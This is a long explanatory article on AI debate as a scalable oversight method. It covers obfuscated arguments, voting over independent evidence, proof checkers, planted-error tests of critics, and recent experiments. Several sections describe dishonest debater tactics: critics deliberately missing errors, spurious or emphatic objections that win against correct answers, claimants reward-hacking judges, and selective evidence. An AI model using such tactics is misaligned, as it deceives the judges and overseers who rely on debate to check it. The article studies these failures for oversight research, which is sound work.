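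Robustness isn't needed if the answers have enough mathematical structure. Another of their protocols requires only one question when a low-degree polynomial gives the answers. The claimant commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier compares them with the true answer at a random point. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so the verifier would almost certainly detect even one wrong answer. The lower bound doesn't apply here because it is no longer possible to reverse just a few answers. Databases can be converted into this form, but there is no known way to do the same for human judgement.

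## Rebuilding a true argument or showing that its flaws would be found

A limit on sensitivity rejects a correct proof if too many of its steps are essential. An honest claimant can respond by rebuilding the argument so that a few errors would not matter, or by keeping it and trying to convince the judge that somebody would have found any flaw.

### Letting independent evidence vote

Brown-Cohen and colleagues based their method of rebuilding on work from the 1950s by John von Neumann, a mathematician who studied how to make reliable machines from unreliable parts. His solution was to use several copies of each part and go with the majority. In debate, the unreliable parts are the judge's answers to individual questions:

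1. The claimant starts with an argument whose steps must all hold.
2. For each question that the judge might have to answer, the claimant finds several items of evidence that go wrong for unrelated reasons. The majority settles the question.
3. One level up, the claimant builds several versions of each claim, each from fresh evidence, and takes the majority of those.
4. It repeats this at every level up to the main conclusion.

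Suppose an argument has ten essential steps and each item of evidence has a 1% chance of being wrong. With one item per step, the argument has a 9.6% chance of failing. With three items per step, a step fails only if at least two of its items are wrong, which has about a 0.03% chance of happening. The whole argument then has about a 0.3% chance of failing.

This depends on the errors being independent. In the last column below, a dishonest critic still doubts each item by 1% but can link the doubts however it likes:

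| Items per step | Chance of failure if errors are independent | Chance of failure the critic can claim by linking errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 16.7% |

With three items per step, the critic claims that errors always come in pairs. If each step has a 1.5% chance that two of its three items are wrong together, each item is wrong 1% of the time. The critic also claims that no two steps fail at once, which brings the total chance that some step fails to 15%, so the extra evidence has made the argument easier to attack.

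In their first preprint, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that voting makes arguments stable, but they used a definition of stability that didn't let the critic link its doubts in this way. Under the corrected definition, which does let the critic link them, the argument with one item per step needs a ρ of 10, and the one with three items per step needs a ρ of 15. Voting therefore helps a conjunctive argument only if the rules let the judge use the fact that the items are independent.

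#### Rebuilding the whole argument

The claimant might do better to look for several separate arguments for the conclusion. In the physics question about the floating ice cube, one argument is to compare the weight of the ice with the weight of the water it displaces, and another is to melt an ice cube in a marked glass. A mistake in the first wouldn't affect the second.

Suppose the claimant has three such arguments and the conclusion follows if any two are correct. If the conclusion is false, at least two of the three must be wrong, so a critic who picks one at random has at least a two-in-three chance of picking a bad one. What happens next depends on how long each argument is:

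- If each has ten essential steps, the critic then has at least a one-in-ten chance of picking a false step. The overall chance is 1 in 15, compared with 1 in 10 for a single argument of ten steps.
- If each has two essential steps, the overall chance is 1 in 3.

Three long arguments are harder to check than one, so the claimant gains only if the new arguments are short or still hold despite a few errors. The gain can be large when the evidence is many short items that support the conclusion directly. For example, if 99 papers all support a claim that needs only a majority of them, ρ is just under 2, whereas it would be 99 if the claim needed every paper.

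#### How much evidence the claimant needs

The construction also uses a lot of evidence. The second vote can't reuse evidence from the first, because versions of a claim that share evidence also share its errors. If each vote has κ items and the argument has *d* levels, the claimant needs

κ^*d*

independent items for every question in the original argument. With five items per vote and six levels, that is 15,625 items for each question.

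Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that each item need be right only two thirds of the time if the claimant supplies more of them, and that the number of extra items grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. But few real questions have even dozens of unrelated sources of evidence.

### Why the judge must know that the evidence is independent

Five news reports may all repeat the same press release. A judge who checks each report will find that it says what the claimant claims, but the judge would find the same if five reporters had investigated separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that no set of such checks can establish that the reports are independent, so the judge has to know something about where the evidence came from.

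A mistake about independence is more dangerous than a mistake about stability because it can lead a debate to accept a false conclusion. If a claimant uses an unstable argument in prover-estimator debate, the protocol may reject a true conclusion, but it doesn't reward false ones. If a designer tries to avoid that rejection by replacing the question with a majority vote over related questions, the vote might give a different answer from the original question. The debate could then correctly establish the result of the vote and still reach a false conclusion.

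A dishonest claimant can also create this problem by choosing what to include. Suppose a field has 1,000 studies whose errors really are independent, and 10% of them point the wrong way. A random sample of 99 would almost never have a misleading majority, but the claimant can search all 1,000 and submit 99 of the 100 misleading ones. In Li and colleagues' example, the vote covers the published papers in an area, which gives the claimant much less freedom. A rule of this kind has to specify which evidence counts before the claimant picks any.

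Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters could debate whether the evidence is independent. An honest critic might win by naming the press release or the shared dataset, which the judge can look up. A dishonest critic of independent evidence can't name a shared source, but can still say that the items probably share some hidden cause of error, which is another form of the complexity objection. The judge can require the critic to name the common cause, but then a dishonest claimant wins whenever a real common cause is too hard to find.

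In their post about the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether stable arguments exist under weaker conditions than independent evidence. They also leave open how often people can find independent evidence in practice, and whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

### Arguments that resist rebuilding

Beth Barnes doubts that everything a model knows has a short, stable argument. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she says counterexamples seem easy to find and gives Christiano's example of unsupervised translation. A model might learn to translate between two languages from huge amounts of text in each, without ever seeing a translated sentence. It could become very good at this even if no person knew both languages.

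Suppose such a model translates a certain word as "left" and can cite thousands of sentences in which that translation makes sense. Each sentence supports the translation only if the model has understood the other words correctly, and it learned those from the same text. If it had swapped "left" and "right" everywhere, most of the sentences would still make sense. Thousands of sentences may therefore provide only a few independent pieces of evidence, such as a passage about which hand most people write with.

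Barnes adds that cases like this may be relatively rare. Several more ordinary kinds of argument are also hard to rebuild:

- A long calculation gives a wrong answer if any step is wrong. Repeating it with the same method may repeat the same mistake.
- Some historical claims depend on a single surviving document, and later accounts all copy it.
- A claim that something never happens, such as a program never leaking a password, can fail because of one exception. Many successful tests don't rule this out if they all miss the same unusual input.

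Mathematical proofs belong with the long calculations. Many theorems have only one known proof, and for these it makes more sense to check the steps more reliably than to look for other evidence. Mathematicians do sometimes find several proofs of one theorem, and two short proofs by different methods are good evidence for it.

### Giving exact claims to a proof checker

Some subclaims are exact enough for a computer to check. The claimant could prove its mathematical subclaims in the proof language Lean and debate only the rest. Lean's checker accepts a correct proof however long it is, and rejects one with a single false step among a million. A dishonest critic therefore can't defeat a correct proof by calling it complex, so the symmetry objection doesn't apply to claims the checker has accepted.

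The checker also makes the rest of the argument more stable. Suppose an argument has 100 essential steps, 90 of them mathematical. If the claimant proves those 90 in Lean, an error can only be in the other ten. The sensitivity falls from 100 to 10, so the critic needs about a tenth as many random draws to catch a false conclusion.

But somebody has to translate the claims into Lean's language, and the translation may be wrong. Suppose the claimant says that a program sorts lists correctly and proves that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy the formal statement, which doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. The proof would be valid but wouldn't support the claim.

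The debate can deal with this more easily than with the proof. A formal statement may take only a few lines even when its proof takes thousands of pages, so the judge can often read the whole statement. An honest critic of a bad translation can also point to a specific problem, such as the program that returns an empty list, while a dishonest critic of a good translation has no such example to give.

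When a claim is about the physical world, the checker can verify only part of the argument. For example, it can verify that a bridge will hold a certain weight if the steel has a certain strength, but the debaters still have to settle whether the steel is that strong.

#### The Kepler conjecture

In 1998, the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the pyramid stacking greengrocers use for oranges. That stacking fills about 74% of the space. The proof had around 300 pages of text and relied on extensive computer calculation.

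The *Annals of Mathematics* asked a panel of 12 referees to check Hales's proof. After several years, the head of the panel reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the calculations. The journal published it in 2005. By then, Hales had started a project to write the entire proof in a form that a computer could check, and his team finished in 2014.

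The referees had relevant expertise, several years and no reason to obstruct the author, but they still couldn't check every part of this true complex argument. A judge who rejected every argument that experts couldn't fully check would have wrongly rejected this one for 16 years. The machine-checked version solved the problem without making the proof simpler or less dependent on individual steps, but it took a team more than ten years.

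AI systems could greatly reduce this work. In October 2026, Li and colleagues listed automatically verifiable proofs, numerical answers and software tests among the training signals behind recent progress in AI. They also noted that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has used a process similar to debate, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. They turn to debate for work that can't be checked automatically, such as a social science project full of judgement calls.

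### When finding no flaw is good evidence

An honest claimant who can't rebuild the argument or formalize it can try to show that its flaws would be easy to find. Suppose a judge thinks the argument is 50% likely to be sound, and a critic who would find a flaw 95% of the time if there were one reports none. As in the primality example, the judge's belief should rise to about 95%. If the critic would find a flaw only 10% of the time, it should rise to only about 53%.

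The 95% depends on both the argument and the critic. A proof in algebra may be easy for an algebraist to check and impossible for a chemist. This is why Barnes calls an argument obfuscatable only if the debaters themselves couldn't easily tell which branch contains a flaw.

Barnes and Christiano had described two ways in which an honest debater with a true conclusion can get stuck:

- Every argument that people can understand is so long and awkward that the model itself might not find a flaw in it.
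- The model has an argument in which it would find any flaw, but can't convince the judge of this.

The second case is more promising, because the debaters have the knowledge that the judge needs. But neither Barnes's comments nor the later work by Li and colleagues provides a protocol for getting this knowledge from them. This is hard because the judge needs to know what would have happened if the argument had been flawed. If the argument is correct, there is no flaw to find, so the debate never tests whether the critic could have found one.

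The debaters also have to be very good at recognizing the faulty branch. Suppose the tree has ten forks and a critic picks the faulty branch 95% of the time at each one. It reaches the flaw only about 60% of the time, so if it finds none, a 50% belief that the argument is sound rises only to 71%. To find the flaw 95% of the time, it has to choose correctly at about 99.5% of the forks.

#### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

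People can badly overestimate how easily others would find a flaw. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890.

Kempe's method colours a map one region at a time. If all four colours surround a region, the method frees one of the colours by swapping two colours along a chain of connected regions. When the region has five neighbours, the method sometimes needs two swaps. Each swap works on its own, but the first can change the chain that the second depends on, so that doing both leaves two neighbouring regions with the same colour. Heawood showed this with a map on which the method fails.

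If a judge in 1889 had given the proof a 50% chance of being correct, and assumed that readers had an even chance each year of finding any flaw, then after ten years in which no one found one the judge would have been 99.9% sure that the proof was correct. That yearly chance was probably much too high. The ten years also weren't independent tests, because people who believe that others have checked a proof may read it less carefully. A majority vote also fails when its items share a source, because they aren't independent.

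Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. Kempe's flawed proof therefore had a true conclusion, so it wasn't an obfuscated argument. But it shows that a flaw can be hard to find even when it is easy to demonstrate with the right example.

### Testing the critic with planted errors

The judge could measure a critic's ability to find errors instead of guessing it. A third party would make copies of the claimant's argument, plant one error in each copy, and mix them with the original. The critic would then search every version without knowing which contained errors.

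Suppose the critic finds the error in 38 of 40 altered copies and finds none in the original. The best estimate is that it would find an error 95% of the time, but with only 40 copies, the true rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 99%. The judge's belief in the original argument would therefore rise from 50% to between 86% and 99%. If the critic finds only four of the 40 errors, the judge learns very little from its failure to find one in the original.

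In 2024, OpenAI used planted errors for a related purpose. It trained a model called CriticGPT to criticize code, partly with examples into which contractors had inserted bugs. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that didn't exist. Such false reports matter less in a debate if the critic has to name a specific step that the judge can check.

#### Errors that nobody knows how to plant

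Whoever plants an error usually has to know that it is an error. The flaw in an obfuscated argument is a false statement that neither debater can recognize as false. Planted errors will therefore tend to be easier to find than these flaws. A critic might find 95% of the planted errors and still have almost no chance of finding the flaw in the argument built from A, B and C. The judge would then trust that argument because the critic had done well on the test.

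In some subjects, the planter can know more than the debaters. To test a critic on the argument about RSA-2048, the planter could multiply two very large primes, so that it knows the factors of the new number and the critic doesn't. The planter could then falsely claim that the number has no factor in a certain range, and the critic would almost never be able to refute this. The judge would correctly conclude from the test that the critic's failure to find a factor of RSA-2048 means very little.

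This works because multiplying primes is much easier than factoring the result. In physics or law, it isn't clear how anyone could plant errors that are as hard to find as natural ones. Researchers could instead use old arguments whose flaws took years to discover, such as Kempe's proof, but these are scarce, and a model may have read about the flaws during training.

Neither the claimant nor the critic should plant the errors. The claimant would choose obvious ones because it wants the critic to look capable, and the critic, who wants to look incapable, would choose errors that nobody could find.

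#### Pretending not to see

A dishonest critic of a true complex argument can also cheat by missing errors on purpose. Suppose it could find 38 of the 40 planted errors but reports only four. The judge concludes that it would probably miss a real flaw too, and lets its complexity objection stand.

A low score doesn't show that the critic is dishonest, because an honest critic of an obfuscated argument also wants the judge to distrust it and so has the same reason to do badly. The judge also can't tell whether a critic scored low because it couldn't do better or because it didn't try.

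Rewarding the critic for each planted error it finds would reduce this problem. If winning the debate is worth 1,000 points and each planted error is worth 30, a critic who deliberately misses 34 errors gives up 1,020 points to gain at most 1,000, so it does better to report them all. The reward also motivates honest critics to find planted errors. This helps if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real flaw. If they are easier, the honest critic's high score on them will lead the judge to accept the obfuscated argument.

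The designer could instead give the test to a separate copy of the critic that has no stake in the debate and gets points only for finding errors. The copy would search the original along with the altered versions, and since it couldn't tell them apart, it would have no reason to search the original less carefully. The judge could then rely on what the copy finds and ignore the critic's claim that it can't spot errors well enough.

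This requires the copy to be as capable as the critic and to try equally hard on every version. If planted errors have a recognizable style, the copy could learn to look only for that style and still earn nearly all the points. It would then miss natural errors without intending to deceive anyone. The planter would have to keep changing the kinds of errors it plants, and the judge would need some natural errors to check that the copy's score still reflects its ability to find them.

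## What experiments have measured

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how often a dishonest critic wins by calling a true argument too complex. Researchers would need to compare arguments whose flaws neither debater can locate with true arguments of similar length, and let critics make the same complexity objection to both. They would also need to report false acceptances and false rejections separately, because a remedy can reduce one and increase the other without changing overall accuracy. Several recent experiments meet some of these requirements, and a few show critics exploiting related weaknesses.

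### A prover-estimator game in which neither side learned much

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play prover-estimator debate, in what they describe as the first full trial of the protocol. They began with a one-billion-parameter model and later used models with three and eight billion. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The claimant defended one of the answers, and larger commercial models decided the leaves by majority vote.

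Guan and Hou trained the critic to minimize the squared difference between the probability it gave a subclaim and the subclaim's truth value, not to win the debate. A critic that always gave 50% would score 0.25, where lower is better. A dishonest critic that gave true subclaims low probabilities would only have worsened its score. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether critics would exploit the rules if they were rewarded for winning.

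Neither side gained much from training. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%. The smallest claimant's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost as it had before training. The larger claimants' average rewards stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the claim above them, and the critic's probabilities were all close to 50%.

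Guan and Hou write in their abstract that agents exploited weaknesses in the critic, but the claimant barely changed and earned almost no reward, which doesn't support this. The negative rewards also don't show that honest claimants lost on true claims, because the paper doesn't report results for true and false claims separately. Guan and Hou call the failure structural and not a matter of scale, yet they list the small models, the shallow trees and the lack of tasks with hidden flaws as limitations.

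Their result does suggest that the protocol is hard to train, but it says little about how the debaters would behave if training succeeded.

### Critics that won almost every debate

Larger models learn to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early study, found that judge accuracy rose four points after debate training.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate also improves the claimant's answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. Reward hacking means earning high rewards without doing the task well. They used competition mathematics problems and hid the known answers from the judge, using them only to measure accuracy. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both claimant and critic,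 and a smaller model judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the claimant, it got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

Without a critic, the claimant learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

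But this worked only after the researchers limited what the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic soon won on almost every problem. The claimant could solve a little under two thirds of the problems before training, so the judge must have been rejecting many correct solutions. A complexity objection that carries no penalty should also lead the judge to reject correct solutions, although Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's wins in these runs to the judge's bias towards long answers.

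*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words per critique, with a penalty for exceeding them. The limits stopped the critic from dominating, except occasionally at 150 words. The claimant's solution had no such limit. In a post of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the limit may stop the critic from explaining a real but subtle flaw, so that the judge misses it. A limit that protects correct solutions from a dishonest critic can therefore also make wrong solutions harder to expose.

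#### What the critics learned to say

Kenton and colleagues prompted some critics to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws. Early in training, critics often conceded. By the end they rarely did, regardless of their prompt, because objecting earned more reward.

One tactic that convinced the judge was pointing out steps that the claimant really had skipped or hadn't justified. Like a complexity objection, this criticism can be accurate even when the solution is correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that critics also emphatically claimed that a solution contained a fatal flaw. Neither account gives the number of correct solutions that lost to these tactics.

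The paper's main measure of the judge, the Matthews correlation coefficient, doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes were accepting wrong solutions or rejecting correct ones either. It combines all of a judge's correct and incorrect verdicts into one number between −1 and 1. With 50 correct solutions and 50 wrong ones, a judge whose only mistakes are accepting 20 wrong solutions scores about 0.65, the same as a judge whose only mistakes are rejecting 20 correct ones.

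Another of their experiments shows how hard an honest critic's job can be. The researchers used the known answers to train a critic to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this accurately. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdicts or that its verdicts were too noisy.

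They also tried letting debates end in a draw. In preliminary runs, this did no better than training without a critic.

#### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. The claimant's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques. The judge rejected correct solutions more often as training went on.

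These results are compatible because training responds to the difference in reward between good and bad answers. Suppose a critic pressures the judge so much that it accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions lose, but a claimant still wins more often with a correct solution than with a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they weakened the judge and told both debaters to mislead it. The judge performed worse than in ordinary debates, but the claimant's accuracy peaked at about the same level.

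This is less reassuring for true complex arguments. If the judge accepts 20% of true complex arguments and 20% of obfuscated ones, the claimant has no reason to prefer the truth. The mathematics experiments can't show how often this happens, because a judge can often work through a competition problem and compare answers. The judge in the main experiment could solve about two thirds of the problems alone.

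Letting the claimant rebut a critique helped when the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer in fewer than 50 words and without first reasoning in private. The claimant's accuracy then held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. With the ordinary judge, preliminary runs showed no advantage from a rebuttal.

### Counting the two errors separately

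*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the clearest figures for both kinds of error. The experiments involved no training. A stronger model proposed an answer, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems, with hidden tests, and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

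These debates improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five pairs of models, compared with consultancy, in which the claimant defends its answer without a critic. For those three pairs, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points as a share of all cases, while false rejections changed by less than three points.

Dividing their counts by the number of correct and wrong answers gives the error rates in the debates:

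| Debater and judge | Wrong answers the critic endorsed | Wrong answers the judge accepted | Correct answers the critic disputed | Correct answers the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 22% | 22% | 1% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 51% | 47% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 27% | 33% | 5% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 53% | 42% | 4% | 5% |
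| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 37% | 43% | 16% | 12% |

The judges accepted far more wrong answers than they rejected correct ones. The critics endorsed between about a fifth and a half of the wrong answers. Since claimant and critic were the same model, these cases may include flaws that neither could find. But nobody tested whether the model could have found any such flaws with more effort, and the arguments weren't especially long.

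The low rates of false rejection are less encouraging than they look, because these critics had little reason to be dishonest. In the code-judging task, critics were told that the exercise was collaborative and that they would lose if they disputed a solution the judge found correct. In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, critics gained by objecting to everything and learned to do so.

The same instructions told the judge not to reject a program without a specific input on which it fails, so worries about the program's structure weren't enough. In effect, this rule bans complexity objections, which also protects a faulty program if nobody can find the input that breaks it. Elasky and colleagues didn't compare error rates with and without the rule. The rule can't be the only reason for the false acceptances, since judges also accepted many wrong answers when there was no critic.

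The researchers say that the theory of obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their protocol, which has a different structure from the one in the theory. This is a fair point about the theorems, but in any debate format, a judge can accept a false conclusion because neither debater found the flaw.

#### When more debate exchanged one error for the other

The weakest pair in the table shows that overall accuracy can miss a change in the kinds of errors a judge makes. When the judge saw only the proposed answer and the critic's first response, 11.1% of all verdicts were false acceptances and 11.4% were false rejections. Adding later speeches from both sides changed these to 14.9% and 7.5%. The total error rate barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.4%, although the added speeches made the judge more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

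For the three pairs that benefited from debate, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in at least 94% of cases.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Claude Opus reviewed the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts and found independent checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. Nobody has compared Claude Opus's ratings with a person's, so the size of this drop is uncertain.

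*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky and colleagues updated in June 2026, reports that the judge did much worse when the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identifies correctly, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. Harder questions probably explain some of this gap, but a judge that follows an honest critic this closely might also follow a dishonest one.

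A commenter objected that the setup wasn't adversarial debate and sounded more like a grader with extra help. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to test both versions under training.

### When the judge chooses between two answers

People may judge differently from models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 507 participants in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and each participant judged a single debate.

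Participants chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. A single adviser arguing for one side produced no improvement. Weighted voting by groups of people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues grouped their judges by whether they began with a correct or mistaken belief about the general topic. This grouping shows whether debate corrects people or misleads them, but it can't separate false acceptances from false rejections, because a judge who chooses wrongly between one true statement and one false one accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

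Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary debate with a collaborative method in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They collected 620 cases in which two strong models had disagreed about an expert-level question and one was right. In debate, each model defended its original answer, while in the collaborative method the models looked for the point on which their disagreement depended and could change their answers. Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time with the collaborative method and 49.2% with debate.

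The judge contributed very little to the better result. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. When they agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge accepted that too. A judge who ignored the discussion and always picked the more accurate model's answer in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time.

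A cooperative critic has no reason to raise a dishonest complexity objection. But Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are generally honest, and they acknowledge that their method is as vulnerable as debate if either model isn't.

### Whether these experiments could have detected obfuscation

Geoffrey Irving considers the experiments that followed the 2020 physics debates too weak to detect obfuscation. The more recent ones have much the same gap:

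| Study | Flaws neither debater could locate | Complexity objections | Separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and Hou | None by design | The critic could only give probabilities | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | None by design | The critic could raise them, but nobody counted them | Not in the main results |
| Elasky and colleagues | Possible, but not identified | The rules for judging code gave them no weight | Yes |
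| Carro and colleagues | None by design | Either side could raise them, but nobody counted them | Impossible with two fixed answers |
| Jiang and colleagues | Possible, but not identified | The cooperative method gave no reason to raise them | No |

Weak debaters make a poor test because they may be unable to build an obfuscated argument. The Llama models in the prover-estimator trial couldn't even produce subclaims that fitted together. Weak judges also make a poor test, because a critic that can win by writing at length or sounding certain doesn't need to learn subtler tactics. The absence of obfuscated arguments in these transcripts therefore doesn't show that stronger debaters wouldn't use them against a judge who isn't swayed by length or confidence.

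Beth Barnes has called for well-trained judges and a high standard of reliability. Participants who judged a single debate scored 57.6%, far below the physics team's target of 90%. They had no chance to learn how debaters mislead people, so we can learn little from their errors about what a practised judge would miss.

Showing that a judge is highly reliable also takes many debates. The Gemini judge rejected none of the 75 correct answers, but a judge that wrongly rejects almost 4% of correct answers would still make no errors in 75 cases about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, researchers would need about 300 correct arguments with no false rejections. They would also need a separate set of obfuscated arguments to measure false acceptances, and critics rewarded for winning against both kinds of argument.
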